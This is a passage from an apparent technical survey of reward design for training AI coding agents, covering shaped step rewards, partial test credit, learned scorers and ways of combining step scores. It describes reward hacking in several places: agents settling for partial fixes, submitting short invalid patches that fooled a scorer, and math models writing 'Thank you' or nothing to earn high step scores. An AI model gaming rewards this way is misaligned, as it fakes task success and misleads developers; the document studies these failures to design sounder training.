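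SWE-MILE gets test results after each edit by running a second, "shadow" sandbox alongside the agent's own. Both start from the same copy of the repository. Whenever an action changes a file, the shadow sandbox repeats the action and runs the scoring tests while the agent continues with its next step. In one training run, this happened about four times per trajectory and took about 9 seconds each time. Because of the overlap, it added only about 2 seconds to a trajectory in which the model spent 327 seconds generating text.

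Replaying edits is practical because a repository in a sandbox behaves the same way each time, unlike a live website. Replay takes much longer when the task is to write a whole repository from a specification. For those tasks, a round of tests took about 309 seconds and an average run needed 27 rounds, so Cui and colleagues ran four shadow sandboxes in parallel and merged some consecutive edits to the same files.

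The last part of the method turns step rewards into credit. An edit often succeeds because of an earlier search, so each step also gets a fraction of the rewards that follow it:

C_t = r_t + 0.2 × (0.9 r_t₊₁ + 0.81 r_t₊₂ + 0.729 r_t₊₃ + …)

A malformed tool call subtracts a further 0.25, which equals the total of the step rewards in a perfect run. Training then adds C_t to the outcome advantage, which compares the run with the others in its group.

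The table applies these formulas to two runs on the date library, where only the file with `clamp_day` is relevant. The agent finds and reads that file in both runs. It then patches `add_months` in one run and makes the correct fix in the other.

| Step | Partial fix: step reward | Partial fix: credit | Correct fix: step reward | Correct fix: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search lists the file | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
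| Agent reads the file | 0.04 | 0.058 | 0.04 | 0.076 |
| Agent edits the code | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Agent submits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total step reward | 0.15 | | 0.25 | |

The correct fix also gets the outcome reward of 1, and the partial fix gets none.

### Where SWE-MILE departs from the theorem

Cui and colleagues write that rewards based on potential differences "naturally prevent reward hacking". The formulas support this claim for the two exploits they discuss. Reading a file again adds no reward because the file's value is already at the maximum. Breaking 10 of the 100 pass-to-pass tests reduces the reward by 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.03, and repairing them adds 0.03. If the repair comes immediately afterward, its backward credit reduces the penalty for the breakage to about 0.025 but doesn't eliminate it.

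However, SWE-MILE never resets the potential to zero, so the run that patches `add_months` keeps its 0.15 for a partial fix. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) makes the general point that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate but can still change which runs training prefers.

Suppose an agent has read the right file and must choose between the two edits. Patching `add_months` always earns 0.10. Fixing `clamp_day` works with probability p and otherwise changes no test results, so on average it earns 0.2p in step rewards and p in outcome reward, or 1.2p in total. The correct fix therefore has the higher expected reward only if its success rate is above about 8%. With a reward of 0.5 for each of the two tests, the threshold was 25%, so smaller step rewards reduce the problem but don't remove it.

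SWE-MILE samples a group of 16 attempts per task. If one attempt succeeds and the other 15 submit the partial fix, each failed run has an outcome advantage of −1/15, or −0.067. Adding the credit of 0.10 gives the partial edit an advantage of +0.033, so training makes it more likely even though the run failed. The successful edit gets +1.2, which is still the larger push overall. With two successes in the group, the partial edit's advantage falls to −0.033, and training makes it less likely.

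A filter in the training procedure further limits the damage. For issue resolution, Cui and colleagues discard any group in which all attempts fail or all succeed, and sample the task again later. The agent therefore can't learn to write partial fixes on tasks it never solves, but it also can't learn anything useful from groups in which every attempt fails.

The credit formula is a second departure because it counts the immediate change in full and later changes at no more than 18%. The agent therefore keeps most of the credit for a gain that it later undoes. The step that made the gain keeps 82% of its credit if the loss comes on the next step and 93% if it comes ten steps later.

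This is reasonable when a careless edit spoiled a real gain, but less so when the gain came from a wrong approach. Suppose the agent patches `add_months`, realizes its mistake, removes the patch and then fixes `clamp_day`. Removing the patch gets a reward of −0.10. The fix on the next step gets +0.20, but only 0.036 of that is credited to the removal, which leaves the removal with a total credit of −0.064. If later rewards counted in full, it would get +0.10. The agent can avoid the penalty by fixing `clamp_day` before removing the patch, and in a successful run the outcome advantage will usually outweigh the penalty anyway.

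Backward credit reduces the penalty for good edits that temporarily break tests. When the agent changes `clamp_day` to require a year, 40 tests fail and the step reward is −0.06. If the next two edits update the callers, they receive 0.125 and 0.135, and backward credit raises the first edit's reward to −0.016, about a quarter of the original penalty.

Adding Grześ's repayment to SWE-MILE would probably make it worse. Since the formula gives most of each reward to the step where it occurs, submitting would take nearly the whole repayment, a penalty of 0.15 for the partial fix and 0.25 for the correct one. The repayment works only if every earlier step shares it in full, but then the step rewards no longer systematically influence training, as shown above. SWE-MILE's step rewards have that influence because the formula credits each one mostly to its own step, which is also why the theorem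 doesn't apply to SWE-MILE.

For whole-repository tasks there is a third departure. These tasks can have thousands of tests, so the step reward is based on the number of tests gained or lost, and Cui and colleagues limit it to keep single steps from dominating:

r_t = 0.1 × (change in passing tests, limited to between −6 and +3)

With limits like these, the rewards no longer cancel out when an agent breaks tests and then repairs them. An agent loses 0.6 for an edit that breaks ten tests, then earns 1.0 by repairing them in four edits, none of which repairs more than three. It gains 0.4 overall for returning the code to where it started. If the first edit breaks 100 tests, the penalty is still 0.6, but gradual repairs earn 10. The same limits also favour writing code in small pieces. An edit that makes 30 tests pass at once earns 0.3, while ten edits that add three passing tests each earn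 3.0 in total.

All of these weaknesses are deduced from the published formulas. Cui and colleagues don't describe any agent that exploited them, and their agents' behaviour is evidence against it. An agent that broke and repaired code to earn extra reward would take more turns, but theirs took fewer than agents trained with any of the other methods.

### Results on real issues

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,952 Python tasks. They compared SWE-MILE with GRPO and four methods that add credit for individual steps. They averaged the resolved rates over four attempts at each task.

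| Method | What it adds to the outcome reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | Nothing except a penalty for malformed output | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| G-RA | Gated bonuses for activity | 57.9% | 34.1% | 107.4 |
| GiGPO | Comparisons between runs that reach the same state | 58.4% | 34.7% | 93.5 |
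| GraphGPO | Distance to a successful state | 59.9% | 35.1% | 91.4 |
| SWE-TRACE | Scores from a language model with written criteria | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE | Changes in files seen and tests passed | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

SWE-MILE beats GRPO by 5.6 percentage points on one benchmark and 5.4 on the other, and it takes about 30% fewer turns. G-RA's gated bonuses made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues could not tell whether these bonuses help resolve issues because their agent was too weak, but the agent in this comparison was strong enough to test them.

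There are reasons to discount the lead a little. Cui and colleagues implemented every rival method themselves, two of them without access to the original code. For SWE-TRACE, they replaced the specially trained scorer with a general model, though a stronger one than the model it was meant to imitate. They evaluated checkpoints every five updates and reported the best one for each method, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so it's hard to tell whether the three-point lead over SWE-TRACE would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

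SWE-MILE also had an advantage over GRPO because it ran the scoring tests during the run. That advantage can't explain its lead over GiGPO and GraphGPO, because Cui and colleagues' versions of those methods used the same intermediate test results and file views to decide when two runs had reached the same state.

The comparison with parts of the method removed is more convincing, because everything else stays nearly the same.

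| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |
| Without the navigation potential | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| Without backward credit | 61.4% | 38.3% | 94.4 |
| Without the verification potential | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| Without either potential | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |

The potentials and the credit derived from them account for 4.4 points on Verified and 4.6 on Pro. The rest of the lead over GRPO comes from calculating the outcome advantage differently. Test progress matters more than finding files, which fits the earlier evidence that most failed runs by capable agents still find the right file.

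The two versions compared here also differ in their outcome reward. When a run passes the tests but hits the turn or context limit, SWE-MILE lowers the outcome reward more the earlier the code first passed, to penalize the turns wasted afterwards. The version without either potential gives such runs a flat 0.6. Some of the reduction in turns may therefore come from the outcome reward rather than the step rewards.

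For whole-repository tasks, Cui and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. SWE-MILE also led here, with 33.1 on the NL2Repo-Bench benchmark, compared with 30.9 for SWE-TRACE and 28.0 for GRPO. The limits on step rewards could in theory have encouraged the agent to take more turns than necessary, but it averaged 90, compared with 124 for the GRPO agent.

Performance first rose and then fell as Cui and colleagues increased the weights on the two potentials, and it fell more sharply for the verification weight. They suggest that strong step rewards suppress exploration. Rewarding partial fixes could also explain the decline. If the verification weight were 1 instead of 0.2, the correct fix to the date library would need a 25% chance of success, rather than 8%, to be worth attempting. With exact shaping, the weight wouldn't change which policy is best. But large step rewards can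 also make learning slower or less stable without changing the best policy, so the decline doesn't prove that agents were settling for partial fixes. Counting the partial fixes among the failed patches at each weight would help show whether they were.

### Partial credit for passed tests

SWE-MILE rewards progress during a run. A simpler option is to score the finished program by the share of tests it passes. Developers of models for programming contests disagree about whether to do this. In these contests, the model writes a complete program for a self-contained problem, so it has no repository to search and there is much less need to divide credit among steps.

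DeepCoder-14B is a prominent example of a model trained without partial credit. A program earned 1 if it passed every sampled test and 0 otherwise. Luo, Tan and colleagues released the model in 2025 after training it on 24,000 problems, and it solved 60.6% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at its low setting. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* describes the scoring rule as a precaution against reward hacking, and adds that the team used the 15 most challenging tests for problems that had many. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says the rule was meant to keep the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a later model trained in much the same way, which earned 1 for passing all of a problem's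 tests, hundreds on average, and −1 for a wrong answer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend partial credit in *Beyond Binary*, but their first result is evidence against it. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Far fewer groups had identical rewards, so the model had more to learn from, but it solved fewer contest problems than a model trained on the all-or-nothing reward.

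They blame the number of easy tests. On more than half of the problems in one training set, over 90% of the tests were ones the untrained model already passed more than 80% of the time. Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests with small inputs and 2 hard tests with inputs so large that a slow program runs out of time. A slow but correct program passes all 18 easy tests and scores 0.90. A fast program with a small bug passes both hard tests and 15 easy ones, and scores 0.85. Training rewards the slow program more, though the fast one may be closer to a full solution.

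Their method, VeRPO, divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty. If the 18 easy tests share a weight of 1 and the 2 hard tests share another, the slow program scores 1.0 and the fast one scores 15/18 + 1 = 1.83. VeRPO also gives extra weight to tests that few programs pass, recalculates the difficulties from each group of attempts, and keeps a separate reward for passing every test. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.83 percentage points over other methods, with almost no extra computation.

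DeepCoder's developers selected the hardest tests, and VeRPO gives such tests the most weight, so both treat many easy passes as poor evidence that a program works. But if a program passes 14 of 15 hard tests, DeepCoder's rule gives it nothing, whereas VeRPO gives it a good part of the reward and relies on the separate outcome reward to keep complete solutions ahead. The evidence from *Beyond Binary* favours partial credit with careful weights, at least when most attempts fail. It also shows that using a plain pass rate can be worse than giving no partial credit.

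A plain pass rate would be even less useful for repairing a repository. In the date library, the unpatched code would pass 100 of 102 tests, the partial fix 101 and the correct fix 102. SWE-MILE avoids this problem by counting fail-to-pass tests separately, so the partial fix gets half of the verification potential and the unpatched code gets none. But it weights all fail-to-pass tests equally, which Cui and colleagues list as a limitation. If nine of ten fail-to-pass tests checked the example at the top of an issue and the tenth checked the underlying fault, a patch that fixed only the example would get 90% of the credit for fixing the tests.

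Many issues have only one fail-to-pass test. On these, an agent gets no reward for a partial fix, so it can't exploit the main loophole in SWE-MILE. The test results can still show which of an agent's fifty steps made the target test pass, or which later edit broke something else, but they can't distinguish a promising failed attempt from a hopeless one.

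## Learned step scorers in selection and in training

A language model that reads a failed attempt may be able to judge whether it was promising even when this isn't clear from the test results, and it can score searches and plans in addition to edits. Using such a model to choose among the actions or patches of an agent whose weights stay fixed has usually helped. If developers instead train the agent to earn high scores, it may learn behaviour that the scorer overrates.

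### From text to a score

A scorer reads the issue, some or all of the trajectory, and the step or patch in question. Designs differ mostly in how they turn this text into a score. SWE-Shepherd's process reward model has an added layer that outputs a number directly. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, ask a model whether the agent resolved the issue and compare the probabilities of its two possible answers:

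score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The score is the model's probability of YES divided by the sum of its probabilities of YES and NO, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. Shum and colleagues trained their scorer on about 100,000 trajectories, which they labeled using fail-to-pass tests. It scores whole runs, so it needs a long context window. In one comparison, a version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, while a version with 128,000 could score 99.5%.

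Another option is to give a general language model a rubric, a list of written criteria. The judge in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each candidate action 0 to 4 points on each of four criteria. Suppose the agent working on the date library has just reproduced the bug and proposes two next actions. The points below are invented.

| Criterion | Patch `add_months` | Open the file with `clamp_day` |
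|---|---|---|
| Follows the recommended workflow | 1 | 3 |
| Yields useful information | 1 | 4 |
| Builds on what the agent has learned | 1 | 4 |
| Avoids errors and loops | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 1.5 | 3.75 |

The judge also sees the developers' patch, so it knows that `clamp_day` has to change. Without that patch, both actions might look equally sensible.

In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write a new rubric for each issue. A rubric can specify which code should change, what kind of change it needs, how orderly the work should be and how many steps it should take. For the date issue, it might give a weight of 0.5 to changing `clamp_day`, 0.3 to checking both kinds of date, and 0.2 to never repeating a test without an edit in between. A tidy run that patches and checks only `add_months` would score 0.2. But the model that writes the rubric can misdiagnose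 the bug too. If it gave the 0.5 weight to changing `add_months` instead, the same run would score 0.7.

Han and colleagues trained the scorer that applies these rubrics on pairs of trajectories. In some pairs, one run passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both runs were plausible and a judge model preferred one of them. Training minimizes

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

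Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the preferred run and the other run. The loss decreases as s⁺ − s⁻ increases. It depends only on this difference, so a scorer can rank every pair correctly even if all its scores are too high.

### Selection from a fixed agent

In the simplest form of selection, an agent makes several attempts and the scorer picks one to submit. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A perfect scorer would achieve that rate. Picking at random would give the same 30% success rate as a single attempt, wasting the extra compute but doing no other harm.

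A scorer with systematic errors can do worse than random selection, and having more candidates gives it more chances to choose badly. Shum and colleagues found that scorers with fewer than 5,000 training examples sometimes picked worse patches as the number of attempts grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a failed run that the scorer rates above all the correct ones. Their final scorer worked well even when choosing among 32 attempts, raising the resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max.

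A scorer can also comment on a run in progress. SWE-PRM does this using a taxonomy of common inefficiencies, including redundant exploration, loops, and failure to stop after reaching a solution. IBM Research used proprietary models as the scorer to obtain SWE-PRM's gain of 10.6 percentage points.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built on SWE-PRM with a critic that comments every five or ten steps. The critic checks for 12 kinds of error in specification, reasoning and coordination. For each error it finds, it gives its evidence and suggests in general terms how to recover, without writing commands for the agent.

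The agent's success depends heavily on the quality of the critic. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the resolved rate was 8.8% without a critic, 10.2% with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and 26.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic. Opus also raised the cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28, so Gandhi and colleagues trained small critics to imitate it. In a sample of 132 comments, 67% of Opus's were correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's. Most of the small critic's other comments were broadly right but too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

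A further round of training on pairs of better and worse comments helped. The best small critics raised the resolved rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and Gandhi and colleagues report that all six gains are statistically significant. These gains support step-level guidance much more strongly than SWE-Shepherd's small drop counts against it. SWE-Shepherd could only choose among actions that the agent had already proposed, whereas a comment can prompt an action that the agent would not have considered.

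### Choosing what the agent learns from

Huang and colleagues used their judge to build training data, which is closer to training on the scores. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, the judge picked one, and the agent carried it out. They then discarded every run that failed the final tests and fine-tuned the agent on 500 successful ones. The baseline agent learned from successful runs it had produced without a judge.

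| Resolved on SWE-bench Verified | Weaker starting model | Stronger starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.0% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuned on successful runs | 36.6% | 46.8% |
| Same, with a judge choosing among 3 actions | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| Same, with a judge choosing among 5 actions | 42.6% | – |

The fine-tuned agent also made fewer avoidable errors. With a judge choosing among five actions, 27.8% of the weaker model's runs contained such an error, compared with 32.7% for the baseline. When there were three candidates, having the judge compare segments of five or seven steps worked slightly better than comparing single actions, with resolved rates of 40.5% and 40.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest that differences in quality are easier to see over several steps.

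The judge resolved only 43% of the issues as an agent itself, yet it seems able to help a model that is better at the task. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that judging a step is easier than producing one. But the judge had the developers' patch and the agent didn't, which makes judging much easier. The stronger model also gained only 2.6 points over its starting level, and Huang and colleagues dismiss the baseline's 1.2-point fall as normal fluctuation.

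This design carries little risk that the model will exploit the judge. Failed runs never enter the training data, however highly the judge rates them. The judge also scores only actions from the original model, which has had no chance to adapt to its scoring.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* also trains on failed runs. A critic model judges each step, and training excludes the steps it marks as wrong. This recovers good work from hard tasks, but it relies more heavily on the critic, because the final tests can't confirm that the remaining steps were useful. On the date issue, a critic that judged each step separately might keep nearly everything the agent did after its misdiagnosis.

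### One scorer in both roles

Reinforcement learning repeats this process many times, and each update somewhat changes the agent behaviour that the scorer evaluates. In SWE-TRACE, Han and colleagues used the same scorer to train an agent and to choose the trained agent's actions.

Their abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, but during training the scorer gives one score, s, to each finished trajectory. They combine this with the test results so that every passing run earns more than every failing one. With one possible choice of weights, the reward is

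R = 0.2s if the tests fail

R = 0.8 + 0.2s if the tests pass

During selection, the same scorer rates each action before the agent takes it. The table gives resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified for 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models.

| | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on test results alone | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Trained on test results and rubric scores | 38.9% | 63.5% |
| Same agent, with the scorer choosing actions | 40.7% | 71.2% |
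| Same agent, with several full attempts in parallel | 40.2% | 69.9% |

For the larger model, using the scorer in training added 2.4 points, and using it in selection added another 7.7. Selection takes more compute on every task, increasing the time per issue from 22.4 to 36.5 minutes, while the gain from training requires no extra compute once training is over. Parallel attempts took 63.8 minutes. The smaller model gained only 1.8 points from selection, perhaps because it less often proposed a good action for the scorer to select.

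As with ReCode's gate, training can still favour the worse policy, and here it can even favour one that never passes. Such a policy earns 0.2 with perfect rubric scores, while a policy that passes 10% of the time with rubric scores of 0.5 earns 0.18.

GRPO also weakens the protection that the small weight on s seems to offer. Suppose all four attempts in a group fail, with rubric scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The rewards are 0.04, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.12, but GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so the best-scoring failure gets an advantage of +1.41. It would get the same advantage if the reward were s. On tasks the agent never solves, the scorer therefore determines the whole update. This lets the agent learn from failures, but it gives the scorer the most influence where there are no successes to check it against.

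### Two equally good selectors

Shum and colleagues found that a scorer's success at selection does not reliably predict its success in training. They compared two scorers, A and B, that read whole trajectories. A raised the resolved rate by 4.7 percentage points when used for selection, and B raised it by 4.5. When they trained agents on the scores, the agent trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

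Selection depends only on which attempt comes first, but training uses every score. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at an issue, and the two scorers rate them like this:

| Attempt | Result | Score from A | Score from B | B's score minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolved | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Resolved | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.35 |
| 3 | Failed | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| 4 | Failed | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.05 |

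Both scorers put attempt 1 first, so they are equally good at selection. But training on B's scores would discourage the successful attempt 2 and encourage the failed attempt 3.

Ranking accuracy, or AUC, shows this difference. It is the probability that a scorer rates a randomly chosen resolved attempt above a randomly chosen failed one. Of the four such pairs here, A ranks all four correctly, for an AUC of 1, and B ranks two correctly, for an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The real scorers were closer together, with AUCs of 0.764 for A and 0.669 for B in the 2026 conference version of Shum and colleagues' paper.

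They also measured calibration, which is how well scores match actual success rates. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted attempts into ten bins by score, found the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. Suppose 100 attempts score 0.9 but only 60 succeed, and another 100 score 0.2 and 20 succeed. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15. The measured ECE was 0.077 for scorer A and 0.210 for scorer B.

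A miscalibrated scorer can make training favour the kind of attempt that succeeds less often. If quick patches succeed 60% of the time but score 0.9, and careful ones succeed 70% of the time and score 0.7, training will favour quick patches.

But ECE is an imperfect measure of this danger. A perfectly calibrated scorer does not always produce the same average update as the true outcomes, although Shum and colleagues argue that it does. If half of all attempts succeed and the scorer gives each one 0.5, its ECE is zero, but the agent learns nothing because the scores are all the same. Adding 0.1 to every score can raise the ECE, but it does not affect training with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. The danger depends on whether the scorer overrates some kinds of attempt more than others.

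The comparison also doesn't show that AUC and calibration caused the collapse, because A and B had different training data. Each was trained on 20,000 trajectories, but A's came from several agents and task sets, while B's came from one task set and an agent outside the model family that Shum and colleagues were training. B may have failed because its training trajectories were less like those of the agent being trained.

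Their full-scale training runs combined the scorer with test results by adding 1 to the score of each resolved issue. The combination reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. A run with scores alone improved faster at first but levelled off below the combination. An agent trained on a third, poorly calibrated scorer solved 15.0% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, compared with 30.0% for the agent trained on tests alone.

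### Short patches that fooled the scorer

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) observed a similar collapse in *SWE-World* and could see what the agent was doing. Their system trains coding agents without running any tests. One model predicts the output of the agent's commands, and another, the scorer, uses the final patch and the tests to predict whether the tests would pass.

The scorer has two versions, one that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict and one that doesn't. When each was trained on 4,000 examples, the version with reasoning was right 71.2% of the time and the version without it 57.8%.

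With the reasoning scorer, training was stable and the agent's resolved rate rose from 52.0% to 55.0% on real tests. With the other scorer, trajectories became much shorter after the 20th update because the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the scorer wrongly passed.

An accuracy test before training can easily miss a flaw that the agent could learn to exploit. Suppose a scorer judges 80% of an agent's ordinary patches correctly but passes every empty one, and only 1% of the agent's patches are empty. Its measured accuracy is 0.99 × 80%, or 79.2%, so the flaw lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. An agent trained on the scores can earn full reward by submitting only empty patches, and the scorer's accuracy on those patches would be zero. The same scorer might work well for selection, because the agent is fixed and would keep submitting few empty patches.

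### Adding scores or taking the lowest

A developer who scores every step also has to decide how to combine the scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in mathematics, where a step is a passage of a written solution. For their method, PURE, they trained a process reward model on human judgements of whether each step was correct, then used it to train small language models.

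Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues show the effect on one solution, which had three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. The scorer rated the thinking steps high and the wrong steps low. Summing these scores gave the three thinking steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave every calculation step a negative credit. Training therefore made the model more likely to think about a problem and less likely to calculate an answer, until it described how to solve problems without solving them.

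Researchers who use step scores to choose among solutions often judge each solution by its lowest score, because one false step can make the answer wrong. PURE applies the same idea to training. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by multiplying each step's score rᵢ by a weight:

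wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

They then add up the results as usual. The constant T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. They set T to 0.1, which gives a step that scores −0.6 over a million times the weight of one that scores 0.8.

The next table applies both rules to four invented runs on the date library.

| Run | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for five steps and changes nothing | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
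| Fixes `clamp_day` without a mistake | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Patches `add_months` and submits | 0.8, −0.6, 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Patches `add_months`, removes the patch, fixes `clamp_day` | 0.8, −0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |

Summing the step scores always gives more reward for more planning. Taking the minimum removes that incentive, since a sixth planning step would leave the result at 0.8. But the run that only plans still ranks first, because an agent that attempts nothing difficult never gets a low step score.

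### Three ways to hack PURE's scorer

In PURE's experiments, training with the sum collapsed at the 25th update. With the minimum, it stayed stable for over 200 updates and reached the accuracy of training on final answers in about 30% as many updates. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking:

- The model thought about the problem but never solved it. This came from summing the scores.
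- It wrote the whole solution as one enormous step. The scorer treated a blank line as the end of a step, and one way of calculating advantages penalized solutions with more steps, so the model stopped leaving blank lines.
- It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer judges each step without seeing what comes after it, so it gave these harmless openings high scores without knowing that no solution would follow.

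Using the minimum prevents the first kind, and a different advantage calculation prevents the second. Even with the minimum, the third appeared around update 270, and Cheng and colleagues saw it in every experiment that used only step scores. They consider it inevitable with this type of scorer.

To remedy this, they rewarded correct final answers on 800 of the roughly 8,000 training problems. The model then trained stably and achieved the best average across five benchmarks. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

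| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Final answers on all problems | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Step scores, minimum, and final answers on 10% of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Nearly all of the combined method's lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5% and the other two trained models each scored 60.0%. The three methods scored almost the same on the other four benchmarks. The combined method also had the highest average on two other base models, by about 2 to 3 points. The evidence that a few real outcomes prevent collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make the model much better.

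Training on the sum of step scores collapsed at the same update with or without a few real outcomes. Real outcomes also failed to prevent collapse in a run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores. At update 361 of that run, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Does the minimum suit coding?

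Taking the minimum step score makes sense when a bad step permanently spoils the result. In a written proof, a false line usually invalidates what follows from it. A coding agent, however, can undo a bad edit, and Rahman and colleagues found that agents often recover.

In the table of date-library runs, the minimum is −0.6 both for the agent that submits the partial fix and for the agent that replaces it with a correct one. The steps that repair the mistake come after the worst step, so they earn no credit. Training on the minimum alone would therefore not reinforce recovery from mistakes, which seems to be one of the main things reinforcement learning improves. The sum rewards the repair, but it also credits the mistaken patch with −0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 = +1.0.

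The minimum fits better for actions that an agent can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. It also suits the finished patch. The outcome reward for a coding agent is already a minimum over tests, since one failed test makes it zero. But applying the minimum to steps penalizes the agent for code that is no longer in the patch.

### Keeping the scorer accurate as the agent changes

Masud and colleagues advise developers to check that a substitute reward tracks final success before relying on it, and to score at the finest level where the feedback is trustworthy. One check at the start isn't enough, because training changes the agent.

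*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measures how quickly a scorer can go out of date. The scorer is a learned model that predicts how well research proposals will turn out, and its predictions are used to reward the model that writes them. With a fixed scorer, the gap between predicted and real rewards rose sharply after update 64 and reached about 2.0 by update 96. When the researchers periodically retrained the scorer on results from real runs, the gap was 0.85 at update 96 and fell to 0.17 by update 128.

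A developer of coding agents could do the same by running the final tests on a sample of the agent's latest patches and retraining the scorer on the results. The sample should include patches that the scorer rates unusually highly, because an agent that has found a flaw in the scorer will produce more such patches.

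## Scoring a step by its effect on the chance of success

A developer wants each step to raise the chance that the agent will resolve the issue. Opening the right file, passing a test and getting a high score are all proxies for this. A step reward equal to the change in that chance would never favour a policy that fails more often. But estimating the chance directly takes hundreds of rollouts from every state, which requires a lot of computation in a code repository. Researchers have devised several estimates that need less computation, though they have tested most of them on games, online shopping and mathematics.

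### A reward that adds up to the outcome

Let V(s) be the agent's chance of resolving the issue from state s. The reward for a step is then

r = V(state after the step) − V(state before it)

When the sandbox always responds to an action in the same way, this change in the chance of success is the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The table shows one successful run on the date issue, with invented chances of success.

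| Step | Fail-to-pass tests passing | Chance of success afterwards | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 of 2 | 0.30 | |
| Finds the file with `clamp_day` | 0 of 2 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Patches the caller, `add_months` | 1 of 2 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Reverts the patch | 0 of 2 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| Fixes `clamp_day` | 2 of 2 | 0.95 | +0.50 |
| Submits | 2 of 2 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Total | | | +0.70 |

The patch to `add_months` makes one more test pass but lowers the chance of success by 25 percentage points, because the agent often submits at this point. A reward for test progress would be positive for the patch and negative for its removal, when both signs should be reversed.

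The intermediate chances cancel, so the total is R − V(s₀), or 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If the agent had submitted the patch instead of reverting it, its chance of success would have fallen from 0.20 to 0 and the total would have been −0.30. Every run from this start totals 0.70 if it succeeds and −0.30 if it fails, whatever happens in between. The failed run would still include a positive reward for finding the right file.

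Scoring steps this way is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, except that the final value is the actual outcome. The step rewards already include the outcome reward, so a developer would use them instead of it.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that rewarding an agent with its own advantages gives the same policy update as the outcome reward, because standard training already estimates those advantages. The estimates are noisy, so exact values would let the agent learn from fewer attempts, but they wouldn't change what it learns on average. If the agent never succeeds from any state it reaches, its chance of success is always zero, so every step reward is zero too.

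### What a direct measurement costs

The chance of success depends on which policy continues from the state, so a developer can't reuse one agent's measurements for another. The measurements also go out of date as training changes the agent.

To estimate V(s), a developer restores the state, lets the agent finish n times and counts the successes. When two states both have a chance near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is

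√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

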